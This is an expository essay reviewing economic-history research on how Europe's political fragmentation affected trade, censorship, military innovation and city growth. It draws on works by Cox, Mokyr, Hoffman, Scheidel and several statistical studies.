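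Cox also compares toll rates. In medieval England, local tolls were usually below 1 percent of the price of the goods, while the general rate on Ottoman caravan routes was 5 percent. Ottoman merchants had to follow official routes, pay at the customs posts along them, and carry a document to prove it. English towns set most local tolls, and a merchant who disliked one town's collectors could go through another. The comparison makes England's charges on trade look somewhat lighter than they were, because it leaves out the heavy duties the crown charged on exported wool. But it shows that merchants could have a choice of routes inside a single kingdom if the king had given up control of the tolls.

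Merchants who could easily send their cargo by another road still wanted a parliament, because they couldn't move their warehouses or mills. Sooner or later a king short of money would seize such property and accept the loss of future trade. A vote on taxes could stop him beforehand, whereas leaving only punished him afterwards. Cox therefore expects political division and parliaments to work best together, and he tests this by checking whether neighbouring cities grew at the same time.

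### Several rulers on one road

Division has the opposite effect when rulers control successive stretches of the same route. Merchants on the thirteenth-century Rhine had to pay one lord after another, and the phrase "robber barons" comes from the excessive tolls these lords charged.

Suppose that traffic on a river equals 1 minus the total toll, so that a total toll of 0.5 cuts the traffic to half of what it would be if passage were free. A single ruler of the whole river earns

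toll × (1 − toll).

This is largest when the toll is 0.5. Traffic is then 0.5 and revenue is 0.25.

Now let nine independent rulers each control a stretch. If the other eight charge 0.1 each, or 0.8 altogether, the ninth earns

toll × (0.2 − toll).

His best toll is also 0.1, so none of the nine has a reason to change. The total toll is 0.9, traffic falls to 0.1, and the nine rulers together earn only 0.09. A single ruler would earn more than the nine do together, and merchants would be better off too. When one of the nine raises his toll, he drives away boats that would have paid the other eight, but he doesn't bear their loss.

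The same lords also had little reason to pay for protection against bandits, since most of the benefit went to the other lords. So the number of states in a region reveals little about how well its merchants were doing. Nine states could control competing roads, or they could each charge a toll on the same road, and both arrangements were common in Europe.

An empire can remove internal tolls, and transit taxes in China were generally low, but it can also restrict trade everywhere at once. The founder of the Ming dynasty, who took power in 1368, banned sea travel and destroyed the great merchant families of the lower Yangzi. Merchants travelling inside China had to stay in hostels that reported their guests to local officials every month. They could not move their trade to a neighbouring Chinese state because none was left.

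### The market for ideas

In *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2007) applies the argument about exit to thinkers. In what he calls the market for ideas, people with a new theory tried to persuade others that it was right. They earned little from persuasion itself, but it could build a reputation that led to a professorship or a post at court.

Rulers competed to employ famous scholars, partly for prestige and partly because they needed doctors, tutors and gunnery experts. Mokyr (2017), in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, gives the example of Vincenzo Viviani, a Florentine mathematician who had studied under Galileo. In 1666 Louis XIV and the king of Poland both offered him well-paid positions, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany kept him by appointing him court mathematician. Viviani gained from being able to leave, even though he stayed.

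Suppressing an idea required the authorities to cooperate. A ban on a book had to hold almost everywhere, because one town with a printing press could undo it. The Habsburgs, the Bourbons and the popes all disliked religious and political novelty, but they were rivals, and the Protestants were just as divided. Even committed conservatives quarrelled. Pope Paul IV denounced Cardinal Pole, who led the Catholic reaction in England, as a heretic. The Jesuits wanted to stamp out Copernican astronomy and the mathematics of infinitely small quantities, but they had no power to do so north of the Alps. When the authorities did act together, they could succeed, as in 1415, when they executed the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus.

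Writers learned to use these divisions. After the Sorbonne condemned a book by the philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius in 1758, he spent time in England and then in Prussia. Voltaire bought an estate at Ferney, just inside France, where he could escape quickly across the Swiss border but wasn't subject to Geneva's rules against private theatres. Authors who couldn't leave could still publish abroad. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Mokyr writes that Galileo's last great work, on mechanics, came out in the Dutch city of Leiden in 1638, although the Inquisition had confined him to his house near Florence. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam gave Hamburg as the place of publication on a title page to mislead the censors.

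Division within states also helped writers. Universities, towns and guilds often had their own courts, so a writer in trouble with one authority could sometimes get protection from another nearby.

### Why division was not enough for ideas

India, the Middle East and Africa were also divided for much of their history, and Mokyr accepts that this is a serious objection to any theory based on division alone. He answers that the size of the audience also matters. Writing a book on astronomy takes the same work whether fifty people read it or five thousand, so scholars with only a small local audience have less reason to write one. He compares this with a 1769 letter to James Watt, in which the manufacturer Matthew Boulton said it was not worth making Watt's steam engine for three counties, but well worth making it "for all the world".

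European scholars had a large audience because they shared a religion and a language, as Jones pointed out, and also had printed books and an improving postal service. They called their network the Republic of Letters. Its members wrote to each other across borders, tested each other's claims, and gave the credit for a discovery to whoever announced it first. This discouraged secrecy, since a scholar gained no reputation from an unseen result. Rulers could also use the network to decide whom to hire. A duke could not judge mathematics himself, but he could find out whom other mathematicians admired.

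Hume had argued that neighbouring states needed to be in contact. Mokyr adds an economic reason and describes the institution that kept them in contact. His argument depends on both competition and a large audience, because an empire can lack competition and isolated states can lack a large audience. The Ottoman Empire, for example, had millions of subjects, but nobody in it printed a book in Arabic script until 1729.

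This also suggests a partial answer to Vries's question about how political power is connected to steam power. Aristotle's followers taught that a vacuum was impossible. Seventeenth-century experimenters proved them wrong and showed that air has weight. The first working steam engines relied on both discoveries, because they condensed steam, leaving a vacuum, so that air pressure would push down a piston. Mokyr doubts that anyone would have built such an engine without the idea of a vacuum. But he concedes that science offered eighteenth-century manufacturers very little in most fields, and even in 1790 the best chemists couldn't explain why dyes faded.

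Mokyr's evidence is limited because it consists largely of famous people who escaped. We know Galileo's last book because it reached Leiden. A student who gave up astronomy at twenty because it looked dangerous left nothing for historians to find. Measuring such losses requires data on whole populations of scholars.

### What censorship did in Italy

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, studied Italy, where the censors had more success. They identified nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions, and checked who appeared in the Index, the Catholic Church's list of forbidden books, which Rome first issued in 1559.

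The median number of publications per scholar changed as follows:

| Period | Italy | Spain and Portugal | Great Britain and Ireland | All Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 32 | 15 | 27 |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 47 | 77 | 53 |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 33 | 146 | 61 |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 15 | 210 | 59 |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 6 | 137 | 51 |

The early British figures come from only a few dozen people, but Italy's fall is large and appears in every field that Blasutto and de la Croix could identify. They also found that censored authors were unusually productive. Among scholars active in 1470–1539 (many of whose books the Church banned after their deaths), the median censored author had about thirteen times as many publications as the median scholar. By 1680–1749 the ratio was about six. It may have fallen because the ablest people had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example,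 a capable Roman mathematician, gave up mathematics and became an authority on church law. The Church could also have changed its targets.

To estimate the total damage, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model with two kinds of books, conformist and revolutionary. Each generation of authors learns from the books it can get and adds ideas of its own, and printers choose whichever kind looks better. If the odds are the number of revolutionary authors divided by the number of conformist ones, the model reduces to

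next generation's odds = (1 − censorship rate) × (this generation's odds)².

The odds are squared because authors benefit from both the quality and the number of books of their own kind that they can learn from. Without censorship, the revolutionary share therefore grows when it is above one half and shrinks when it is below.

They estimate that the revolutionary share was 52 percent in 1470–1550, or odds of 1.08. Without censorship, the odds would have risen to 1.17 in the next generation. Censors removed an estimated 18 percent of forbidden books, which was enough to lower the odds to 0.96 instead. Once the odds are below 1, they keep falling, and by 1680–1750 the revolutionary share was down to 29 percent.

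Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that average output per scholar, measured on a logarithmic scale, would have been 43 percent higher without censorship. About half of the loss came from books that later scholars could not read, and the other half from talented people choosing conformist work. Italian income per head also fell by about 20 percent over the period, but without that decline, scholars' output would have been only 12 percent higher.

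The figure of 43 percent depends heavily on the model. Nobody can count the revolutionary authors directly, so the starting share of 52 percent is an inference, and it is very close to the tipping point, where a little censorship has a very large effect. War, plague, restrictive guilds and the loss of trade to the Atlantic may also have harmed Italian scholarship in ways that income figures don't capture. The evidence that Italy fell behind after the Index is much stronger than the evidence for how much of that decline the Index caused.

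Italy was divided among Venice, Tuscany, Naples, the Papal State and other states, but the Church operated in all of them, and the censors seem to have applied the Index across much of the peninsula. Outside Italy, the Church struggled to enforce it. Spain was the main exception. The authorities there enforced censorship thoroughly, and Spanish and Portuguese output fell even further than Italy's. A border between states therefore protected thinkers mainly when it also separated ideological powers. Censorship could ruin scholarship in Italy without stopping it elsewhere in Europe, because people in Leiden and London could keep working on the same subjects.

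### Literary inquisitions in Qing China

Chinese scholars had no equivalent of Leiden. Between 1661 and 1788, the Qing emperors prosecuted people whose writings seemed disloyal to the dynasty, in what historians call literary inquisitions. Xue and Koyama (2019), in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, examined 86 cases. Although this is a small number for a country of well over 100 million people, nobody could be sure they were safe.

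The emperor made the final decision in every case, and he followed no fixed rule. One man got into trouble for asking in a poem why the "clear wind", which cannot read, was turning the pages of his book. The word for "clear" is also the name of the Qing dynasty, so officials thought he was insulting the rulers as uncultured. Another man criticized the "clear wind" and praised the "bright moon", which could refer to the previous dynasty, the Ming. The emperor pardoned him at the last moment, saying that poets used both phrases all the time. When the Qianlong emperor discovered that a former prefect had helped to publish the works of a disloyal monk, both men were already dead, so he had the prefect's children, grandchildren and in-laws investigated.

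The arbitrariness helps researchers because it made the timing of a prefecture's first case partly a matter of chance (a prefecture is a district below the level of a province). Xue and Koyama compared how prefectures changed after their first case with how other prefectures changed over the same decades. This comparison accounts for any lasting differences between prefectures, such as wealth or family customs, but not for something that changed in one prefecture just as the persecution began.

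The number of local charities served as a measure of people's willingness to cooperate. Local elites founded them to feed the poor, bury the dead and support widows and orphans, and the emperors had no particular reason to attack them. After a prefecture's first persecution case, the number of charities fell by an average of 38 percent relative to other prefectures, and the gap kept widening for four decades. Fewer people became publicly prominent, with the sharpest drop among those who came of age in the decade of a case. In an earlier paper, *The Literary Inquisition*, Koyama and Xue (2015) found that persecution also reduced the number of civil service examination candidates.

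Xue and Koyama trace the effects into the twentieth century. Among people who grew up when villages still ran their own schools, literacy was 5 percentage points lower in the affected prefectures, when only about 15 percent of people could read. Rebellions, a civil war and the end of the monarchy intervened, so this link is less secure than the one with charities. But the difference was greatest in the countryside, shrank when the state took over the schools, and returned when the Cultural Revolution restored local control. One would expect this pattern if the damage was to local cooperation.

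None of these outcomes directly measures new ideas, and a comparison between Chinese districts can't show what scholars would have done in a divided China. The estimates may also be too low, since news of a case probably frightened writers in districts that had none. The studies do show that educated people with nowhere to go avoided public life, and that some stopped preparing for the career that would have made them visible.

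### Who could leave?

Persecuted Europeans needed a place that would take them in, and some could not find one. The Spanish physician and theologian Michael Servetus denied the Trinity, which both Catholics and Protestants condemned. In 1553 he escaped from a Catholic prison in France and went to Geneva, where the Protestant authorities burned him. The Italian monk Tommaso Campanella, a critic of Aristotle, spent twenty-seven years in a Neapolitan prison for plotting against Spanish rule. The Holy Roman Emperor and the Duke of Bavaria interceded for him, which helped make his conditions mild enough for him to write seven books, but he stayed in prison.

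Some protectors believed in the people they sheltered, and others, as Mokyr observes, only wanted to annoy a rival ruler. Europe nearly always had a refuge somewhere, but its location changed, so an exile could not count on staying safe in one country.

Rulers could also punish the relatives that exiles left behind. The philosopher Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant, moved to Rotterdam in 1681 and published freely there. The French authorities arrested his brother Jacob, partly in retaliation for Pierre's writings, and Jacob died in prison in 1685.

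Most Europeans had far less chance of leaving than a philosopher did. A peasant's wealth was in land and animals, and serfs were not free to go. Skilled craftsmen could leave more easily. According to Mokyr, European apprentices could choose a master outside their own family, and many travelled as journeymen after their training, spreading techniques. Rulers understood what they stood to lose, and Britain banned skilled workers from taking their trades abroad until 1824.

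The chance to leave also fails to restrain a ruler who cares more about obedience than about losing people and their wealth. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, he forbade ordinary Protestants to leave the country. Roughly 150,000 to 200,000 left anyway, and Prussia, England and the Dutch Republic welcomed them. Leaving protected the refugees and brought France's rivals weavers, officers, merchants and money, but the crown kept the policy. French Protestants did not regain basic civil rights until 1787.

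## How do rivalry and independent trials lead to better weapons and policies?

The chance to move to another state did little for serfs and did not restrain Louis XIV, but division could have helped Europe even without it. Several rulers deciding separately are more likely than one to try a good idea, and rulers who fight each other have strong reasons to copy whatever works.

### One ruler or ten

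Suppose any given ruler has a 10 percent chance of backing a useful project, such as a new kind of ship. If ten rulers decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The project therefore has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one backer, compared with 10 percent under a single ruler, even if none of the ten is wiser than that ruler.

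They do have to make up their minds separately. If half the time all ten decide alike, perhaps because they consult the same experts or obey the same church, then in those cases ten rulers are no better than one. The chance that someone backs the project becomes

½ × 65 percent + ½ × 10 percent = about 38 percent.

Italy's states were in roughly this position over forbidden books, since the same Church censored all of them.

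An empire can do as well as ten kingdoms if it has ten provinces and each governor decides freely, since the chance is again 65 percent. But if the emperor must also approve, and he approves only one such project in ten, the chance falls to 6.5 percent, which is lower than the 10 percent if he had decided alone. The argument against empires therefore depends on the centre's veto and on officials who think alike, and has little to do with size. Late imperial China had both problems, because the court could forbid a project everywhere and its officials had all studied the same classics for the same examinations.

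An emperor's successors can also reconsider. If ten emperors in a row each have a 10 percent chance of saying yes, the chance that at least one does is the same 65 percent, but ten reigns might take two centuries. Each new emperor can also cancel what the last one started.

None of this helps most people unless rulers copy each other. Suppose the ten kingdoms are equal in size and nobody copies. On average, one person in ten lives under a ruler who backs the project. Under a single emperor, there is a one in ten chance that everyone does. Division makes it more likely that some people benefit, but the average share is the same. If the other nine kingdoms always copy a success, that share rises from 10 percent to 65 percent. Ten rulers will also try more bad projects than one, so they need to recognize failures and drop them. This is another reason Hume, Jones and Mokyr were right to insist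 that Europe's states were in close contact.

### The Ming fleets and Columbus

Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming court sent seven fleets under the admiral Zheng He to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first carried about 27,000 men. The Yongle emperor, who had started the voyages, died in 1424, and his successor cancelled them. The next emperor sent one more fleet, and then the court ended the voyages permanently.

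In a passage Koyama quotes, Scheidel calls the voyages "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". The court launched them at enormous expense, gained no material benefit from them, and stopped them when its preferences changed. Nobody else in China could take over the programme, whereas in Europe rivalry kept ships sailing. Scheidel doubts that Europe's shorter distance to America mattered much, since by the late fifteenth century a longer voyage would not have deterred European sailors.

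Christopher Columbus had several possible patrons. In the mid-1480s he asked the king of Portugal to pay for a westward voyage to Asia, and the king's experts advised against it. He then went to Spain, where a royal commission also turned him down, and his brother tried the English and French courts. A Spanish nobleman, the Duke of Medinaceli, was willing to supply the ships but thought the voyage needed the queen's approval. Ferdinand and Isabella finally agreed in 1492, after conquering Granada, when Columbus was about to leave for France.

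Columbus's appeals to different courts were not fully independent trials. The Portuguese and Spanish experts had read much the same geography, and they rejected him for the same good reason, that he had put Japan at roughly a quarter of its true distance. Even the monarchs who accepted him had refused him before. But he could keep asking, and the Spanish crown knew that a rival might say yes. The voyage was also cheap, with three ships and about ninety men, so Spain risked very little. Once Columbus had returned, others soon followed. Henry VII of England, who had not backed him, sent John Cabot across the Atlantic in 1497.

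Scheidel's comparison is open to the objection, common among historians of China, that Zheng He was not exploring. His fleets followed routes that Asian merchants had used for centuries, and their main purpose was to display the emperor's power and bring foreign rulers to pay tribute. Ending these expensive voyages may have been a sensible decision by a government that needed its money for the northern frontier, where the Mongols captured an emperor in 1449.

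The objection is right about the fleets, but the Ming ban on private voyages is better evidence for Scheidel's argument. A merchant in Fujian who wanted to trade with India could not legally send his own ship, whatever the court did with its own fleet. Many merchants smuggled instead, and the court partly lifted the ban in 1567, so Chinese seafaring survived. But smugglers could hardly build forts and trading companies overseas, as the Portuguese and Dutch did with their governments' support.

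### War as a tournament

Rulers copy each other faster when they are at war. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015) points out that Europeans already held 35 percent of the world's land by 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun. He attributes this largely to gunpowder technology, by which he means guns, warships and fortresses, plus the drill, supply and organization needed to use them. Because China invented gunpowder, he needs to explain why Europeans improved its use the most.

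Rivalry alone does not explain why weapons improve. Eighteenth-century Indian states fought constantly and quickly adopted the latest weapons, yet most of the innovations came from Europe. Hoffman argues that Europe's wars were an unusual kind of tournament, a contest in which the winner takes a prize and the loser gets nothing. Young baseball players enter a similar contest when they give up school for a tiny chance of reaching the major leagues.

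In his model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize, such as territory, trade, glory or victory over heretics. A ruler who enters pays a fixed cost to set up an army and a tax system. He then chooses how much to spend on fighting, and each unit of spending has a political cost, such as a greater risk of a tax revolt. His chance of winning equals his share of the two rulers' combined spending, so he expects to gain

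prize × (his spending ÷ combined spending) − (political cost per unit × his spending) − fixed cost.

If both rulers choose the spending that suits them best, their combined spending is

prize ÷ (first ruler's political cost per unit + second ruler's political cost per unit).

They go to war only if the prize is worth at least

fixed cost × (1 + higher political cost ÷ lower political cost)².

If it is worth less, the ruler with the higher political cost stays out, and the other takes the prize unopposed.

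Suppose two rulers could fight over a prize worth 100, and the fixed cost of war is 10. If each has a political cost of 1 per unit spent, any prize above 40 is worth a war, so they fight and spend 50 between them. If each has a political cost of 5, they still fight but spend only 10. If one has a political cost of 1 and the other 3, they would fight only for a prize worth at least 160, so there is no war and neither spends anything beyond the fixed cost. Rulers can therefore fight often while spending little, or be at peace because one of them is dominant, and neither situation does much to improve weapons.

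Before 1800, most military improvements came from experience in war. When the French invaded Italy in 1494 with powerful mobile guns, Italian architects redesigned fortresses to withstand them, and Philip II of Spain later hired Italian architects to work on his own fortresses. Hoffman treats each unit of military spending as an independent chance to find an improvement, and assumes that both sides can use the best improvement in the next war. To simplify, suppose each unit has a 1 percent chance of producing a major improvement. Rulers who spend 50 units have about a 40 percent chance of getting one, and those who spend 10 have about a 10 percent chance.

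The arithmetic of independent trials applies here too, but the number of trials depends on money, not on the number of states. The model needs only two willing rivals, and adding more makes no essential difference. It also does not require power to be divided within each state. A king who controlled everything at home would still have to improve his artillery if his neighbour was equally strong.

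### Four conditions

Hoffman concludes that gunpowder technology will keep improving through experience only if four conditions hold:

1. Rulers fight often, which requires a valuable prize, low fixed costs and opponents of similar strength.
2. They spend heavily, which requires low political costs on both sides.
3. They fight mainly with gunpowder weapons, not with older ones that have little room for improvement.
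4. They can easily adopt improvements, including their enemies'.

Western Europe met all four conditions. Its leading powers were at war 71 percent of the time between 1550 and 1600, and 43 percent of the time between 1700 and 1750. In the 1780s, military costs took more than 7 percent of national income in France and 12 percent in Britain. These powers had few nomads to fight, so they could concentrate on guns. They also found it hard to keep improvements from each other. The Holy Roman Emperor Charles V could not stop the gunsmiths of Nuremberg, a city in his own empire, from selling firearms to his enemy, the king of France.

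European kings grew up expecting to fight. The future Louis XIII of France was firing real muskets at eight. Kings kept the glory of a victory, while their subjects bore most of the burden of a defeat. Hoffman finds that between 1498 and 1789, no sovereign of a major western European power lost the throne after losing a foreign war. This complicates Scheidel's idea that competition worked by "punishing losers". War destroyed many small states, but the kings of the great powers seem to have improved their armies more from ambition than from fear of being overthrown.

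China did not meet the first three conditions for long periods. A strong dynasty had no neighbour of similar size, so it often had no rival to compete with. Its most dangerous enemies were nomads, who had no cities to bombard, so mounted archers were more useful against them. But people had been using mounted archers since about 800 BCE and had little left to learn about fighting that way. Chinese soldiers did innovate, and the historian Tonio Andrade stresses how often China was at war before 1683, but the pressure to innovate did not last as it did in Europe.

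China also raised little money. In 1776, when England and China were both fighting wars, the English government collected about 180 grams of silver per person, the French about 61 and the Chinese about 8. A review of Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* on the economic history site EH.Net notes that he replaces the older story that China turned inwards in the fifteenth century with an explanation based on low taxes and defence against nomads. On this view, the end of Zheng He's voyages was more a symptom of the court's situation than a fateful mistake.

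India's rulers fought often, but found it politically too difficult to raise taxes and centralize their finances. The Ottomans are harder to explain, because they fought European armies for the same prizes and made excellent artillery in the early sixteenth century. Hoffman again points to revenue, which by the eighteenth century was lower in the Ottoman Empire than in the typical major European power, and lower than in Austria, one of the Ottomans' main enemies. In Japan, the military competition ended when the Tokugawa shoguns won it.

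Nobody can observe a ruler's political costs, which weakens these comparisons. Hoffman infers them mainly from taxes, so he risks explaining low military spending by low taxes, even though the two are nearly the same thing. He admits that China's taxes could have been low because its rulers had less to gain from war. He has some independent support, since other historians have found that fear of revolt limited Chinese taxation and that local elites kept part of the revenue.

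Hoffman also disagrees with Scheidel about how inevitable the outcome was. He traces Europe's tournament to its political history rather than its geography, and thinks a few different events could easily have produced another conqueror. He suggests that if Charlemagne's descendants had stayed united and the Mongols had not conquered China, we might now be asking why China took over the world.

### What happened to the price of guns

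If war was making Europeans better at producing weapons, guns should have become cheaper relative to similar civilian goods. Hoffman (2011) tested this in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, using prices from England, France and Germany. He compared English pistols with spades because craftsmen made both from metal and wood. Between the mid-sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries, the price of a pistol relative to a spade fell to about a sixth of its earlier level.

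He also compared the prices of weapons with the costs of labour, metal, wood and capital. If a gun's price falls faster than these costs, its makers must be getting more out of the same inputs. Productivity typically rose by about 0.6 percent a year for English and French weapons, compared with 0.1 percent or less in most large pre-industrial industries. In Frankfurt, it rose by 3 percent a year between 1399 and 1431 as metalworkers learned to make handguns with less copper. They had to learn cautiously because early cannons often exploded.

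Prices don't reflect improvements in how well the guns worked. Around 1600, a French soldier with a matchlock musket could fire about once a minute, and half his shots misfired. Only 40 percent of the infantry had firearms, while the rest carried pikes to protect them. The infantry therefore averaged 0.2 successful shots per man per minute. By 1750, bayonets had replaced pikes, and every man had a flintlock he could fire three times a minute, with a third of his shots misfiring. The average had risen tenfold, to 2 successful shots per man per minute.

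The price records are sparse. The comparison of English muskets with spades uses only seven musket prices, and for French muskets the estimated growth is 0.1 percent a year, which could easily be chance. But the errors probably don't all favour Hoffman's argument. His prices omit warships, where Europe's lead was probably greatest, and aren't adjusted for the flintlock's improvements over the matchlock it replaced.

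Showing that Europe improved faster than Asia is harder, because nobody has found comparable series of Asian prices. Hoffman has two Chinese musket prices, from 1619 and 1630, both from an official who wanted the army to adopt Western arms. Relative to food prices, these muskets cost three to nine times as much as French and English ones. He considers this too little for a firm conclusion and relies more on evidence from trade. European gunfounders and officers sold their skills across Asia, while hardly any Asian experts sold theirs in Europe. Venetian founders judged the metal in Ottoman cannons captured at the battle of Lepanto in 1571 too poor to reuse without adding better metal.

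Falling gun prices also can't prove that war was the cause, because new products often get cheaper quickly. Printing, another young industry, improved rapidly too. But guns were at least as old in China, so their novelty can't explain why Europeans took the lead.

### Better at war, but better off?

A tournament rewards whatever wins wars, and some of it is also useful in peacetime. England's navy learned to keep sailors healthier with cleaner ships and better food, and its government built an efficient system for collecting excise taxes. Borrowing for war helped create Europe's financial markets, and navies made some trade routes safer. Some data on city growth suggest that states that won territory may also have governed their new cities better, but Hoffman's model doesn't require this.

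Rulers also learn some lessons from defeat more easily than others. After losing the Seven Years' War in 1763, the French could see that they needed lighter field guns, and they redesigned theirs. A king can learn much less from a lost battle about whether his guild rules are keeping weavers poor. He may eventually notice that his rival collects more tax from a richer country, but he could just as well respond by taxing his own weavers more heavily. So military rivalry reduces the adaptation penalty most in armies, navies and public finance, and much less elsewhere.

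Hoffman thinks the damage done by war outweighed the economic gains from the military's rising productivity. Armies destroyed buildings and livestock and interrupted trade. War also employed talented people who could have been improving looms or ploughs, and he asks whether Europe's poor economies were investing far too much in it. Britain may have done better than its rivals partly because it escaped most of the fighting on land.

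He suggests that this could help explain why western Europe industrialized so quickly after 1815, when a century of relative peace freed talent and money for civilian work. Weapons kept improving, even though the leading powers were at war only 23 percent of the time between 1850 and 1900. These states still spent heavily on their armed forces, and research replaced battlefield experience as the main source of new weapons, so they could push each other to innovate with much less fighting.

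## Does the statistical evidence show that political division helped Europe grow?

If political division helped Europe in these ways, the effects should be visible in the growth of its cities. Economists and political scientists have looked for these effects in data on hundreds of cities over many centuries. Their results are more mixed than the books by Mann, Jones and Scheidel suggest, partly because city growth is a rough measure of prosperity.

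### Why count townspeople?

Historians have estimated incomes for some countries, but nobody knows what people earned in most medieval towns. Researchers therefore use a town's population as a stand-in for its prosperity. Townspeople grow little of their own food, so a town can expand only if farmers produce a surplus and traders or tax collectors bring it in. Before industrialization, extra output also tended to support more people rather than make each person richer, so a prosperous town usually became a larger one.

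Most of the European figures come from a catalogue that the economic historian Paul Bairoch and two colleagues published in 1988. It covers about 2,200 towns that had at least 5,000 inhabitants at some time between 800 and 1800. In *Endogenous Parliaments*, Abramson and Boix (2019) checked whether such figures are related to income, and found that regions of western and central Europe with more townspeople per square kilometre in 1800 had higher incomes in 1870. Their estimates imply an income of about $1,700 per head for a region a quarter of the way up the ranking by urban density, and about $2,200 for one three-quarters of the way up.

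This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that every large city was prosperous. Some capitals grew because a ruler spent the whole country's taxes there. The figures are also rough, and are available only once a century until 1700 and every fifty years after that. All the studies below use Bairoch's catalogue, or data built on it, for at least some of their European results. Any serious error in it would affect all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

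### Did neighbouring cities grow together?

Cox's toll model predicted that political division and parliaments would work best together. To test this, he looked for signs of trade in population figures. Cities that trade should tend to grow in the same centuries, because each one's growth gives its neighbours more customers, whereas a capital that lives off taxes grows at its neighbours' expense.

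He used the populations of 1,033 cities in Western Europe, Eastern Europe, the Islamic world, South Asia and East Asia between 600 and 1800. For each city, he added up the populations of the other cities in its region, giving more weight to nearer ones. He then checked whether the city grew faster when this total grew faster.

Before 1200, he found no region where cities clearly grew together. After 1200, he found this only in Western Europe, after allowing for each city's permanent advantages and for whatever affected its whole region in a given century. Rapid growth alone doesn't explain the difference, because Dutch cities grew together while those of the equally dynamic Yangzi Delta did not. London's population helps predict the populations of other English cities, but Istanbul's doesn't help predict those of other cities in Anatolia.

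Inside Western Europe, the pattern was strongest in the most divided areas with parliaments. When a kingdom gained a parliament, its cities became about 50 percent more sensitive to growth nearby, and their own growth rates rose too. Even cities without a parliament tended to grow along with neighbours that had one, as one would expect if their rulers had to match the neighbours' lower tolls. In France, the link between cities' growth rates tripled in strength during the two centuries when the Estates General, the national assembly, controlled taxes, and weakened again after the assembly lost that control.

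The main weakness is that Cox observed neither trade nor prosperity. Cities can also grow together because they are allies in a war, or shrink together because merchants spread disease. He controlled for nearby battles in part of his work. But when he looked only at 1200–1500 and compared cities within smaller areas, the link in Western Europe was still stronger than elsewhere, but he could no longer be confident that it was above zero.

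### What happened when a city changed hands?

If competition rewarded well-run states, cities should usually have passed from worse rulers to better ones. *Creative Destruction in the European State System* (Schönholzer and Weese, 2022) tests this with a digital atlas that shows Europe's borders at ten dates in every year. Between 1000 and 1850, 209 states held at least one of the cities in the data, and four in five cities changed hands at least once.

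When a city changes ruler, the takeover itself may do damage, and the new government may be better or worse than the old one. To separate these effects, Schönholzer and Weese used cities that soon returned to the state that had governed them before. During the Thirty Years' War, for example, Prague passed from the Habsburgs to Sweden and back within two years. Since the same state governed it before and after, any loss of population must come from the upheaval. In Nancy, which France took and held for decades, population change can also reflect the effect of the new government.

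Across the whole sample, cities were about 11 percent smaller at the end of a period in which they had changed hands. The loss was about 16 percent if the two states were at war and 9 percent if they were at peace. Cities that ended the period under a different state gained back about 7 percentage points, so they were still slightly smaller at first.

The estimates were much larger for cities that changed hands only once or twice. A change reduced these cities' population by about 29 percent, but the loss had disappeared by the next date in the data. In a similar comparison, cities that came under a different state gained about 24 percent, and this gain lasted. The size of both effects depends heavily on which cities the analysis includes, but the pattern of a temporary loss and a lasting gain is more consistent.

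Schönholzer and Weese then estimated how good each state was, using a method from labour economics. Economists who want to know which firms pay well can't just compare average wages, because some firms hire more skilled workers. They follow workers who change jobs and see how the same person's pay changes. Here the cities take the place of the workers, and the states take the place of the firms:

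log of population = city effect + period effect + state effect − cost of changing hands + unexplained remainder.

The city effect covers permanent advantages, such as a good harbour. The period effect covers whatever was happening to cities across Europe at the time. Suppose several cities pass from State A to State B, and each becomes about 10 percent larger than expected from its own history and the general trend. State B then gets a score about 10 percent higher than State A's. If some of State B's cities later pass to State C, the method can also compare State A with State C, even if no city ever passed directly between them.

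When a city came under a different state, the new state's score was on average 8.7 percent higher than the old one's. About half of this gain came from a general rise in the quality of states over time. The other half, 3 to 4 percent, came from better states taking cities from worse ones that existed at the same time. This half is the closest anyone has come to measuring Scheidel's idea that competition rewarded winners and punished losers. However, the true average for the overall gain could be anywhere from about zero to 17 percent.

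Schönholzer and Weese found little sign that conquerors chose cities that were about to grow anyway. Before changing hands, these cities had been growing much like the others. The results were also similar for cities that changed hands at the same time as many others, and those changes probably had little to do with any single city's prospects.

The scores are harder to interpret, because a high score means only that cities were larger under that state than otherwise expected. Britain's score could reflect good government, or it could reflect coal and Atlantic trade, which became more valuable while the British state existed. The general pattern holds without the British cities, but other states' scores could also reflect factors other than government.

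Too much competition between states could also hurt cities. Cities gained most if they came under a new state once or twice in their history. From the third time on, the harm began to outweigh the benefits. The British Isles did best from these changes, while Iberia, northern Italy and southeastern Europe did worst. Northern Italy had plenty of competition, but its cities kept changing hands without getting much better rulers.

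### Did war make cities grow?

War also affected cities that nobody captured. Dincecco and Onorato (2016), in *Military conflict and the rise of urban Europe*, mapped 847 battles, sieges and other land conflicts between 800 and 1799. They divided Europe into squares 150 kilometres across and compared the populations of 676 cities after centuries with and without a conflict in their square.

Cities were between 6 and 11 percent larger after a century with conflict nearby. The average city grew by 22 percent a century, so even the lower estimate would account for about a quarter of urban growth. Dincecco and Onorato think the main reason was that country people fled to the safety of city walls. Their results fit this explanation. Battles, which mostly took place in the countryside, had a clear effect, while sieges had a smaller one that could be due to chance. The explanation is also compatible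 with the losses Schönholzer and Weese found, since a captured city was no longer safe.

A city's size did not predict whether there would be fighting nearby in the following century, so the correlation between nearby fighting and city growth probably doesn't arise mainly because armies preferred to attack growing cities. But when Dincecco and Onorato allowed each city to have its own long-term growth trend, the effect fell to about 4 percent and became hard to distinguish from chance. They also found no clear effect in the medieval centuries alone.

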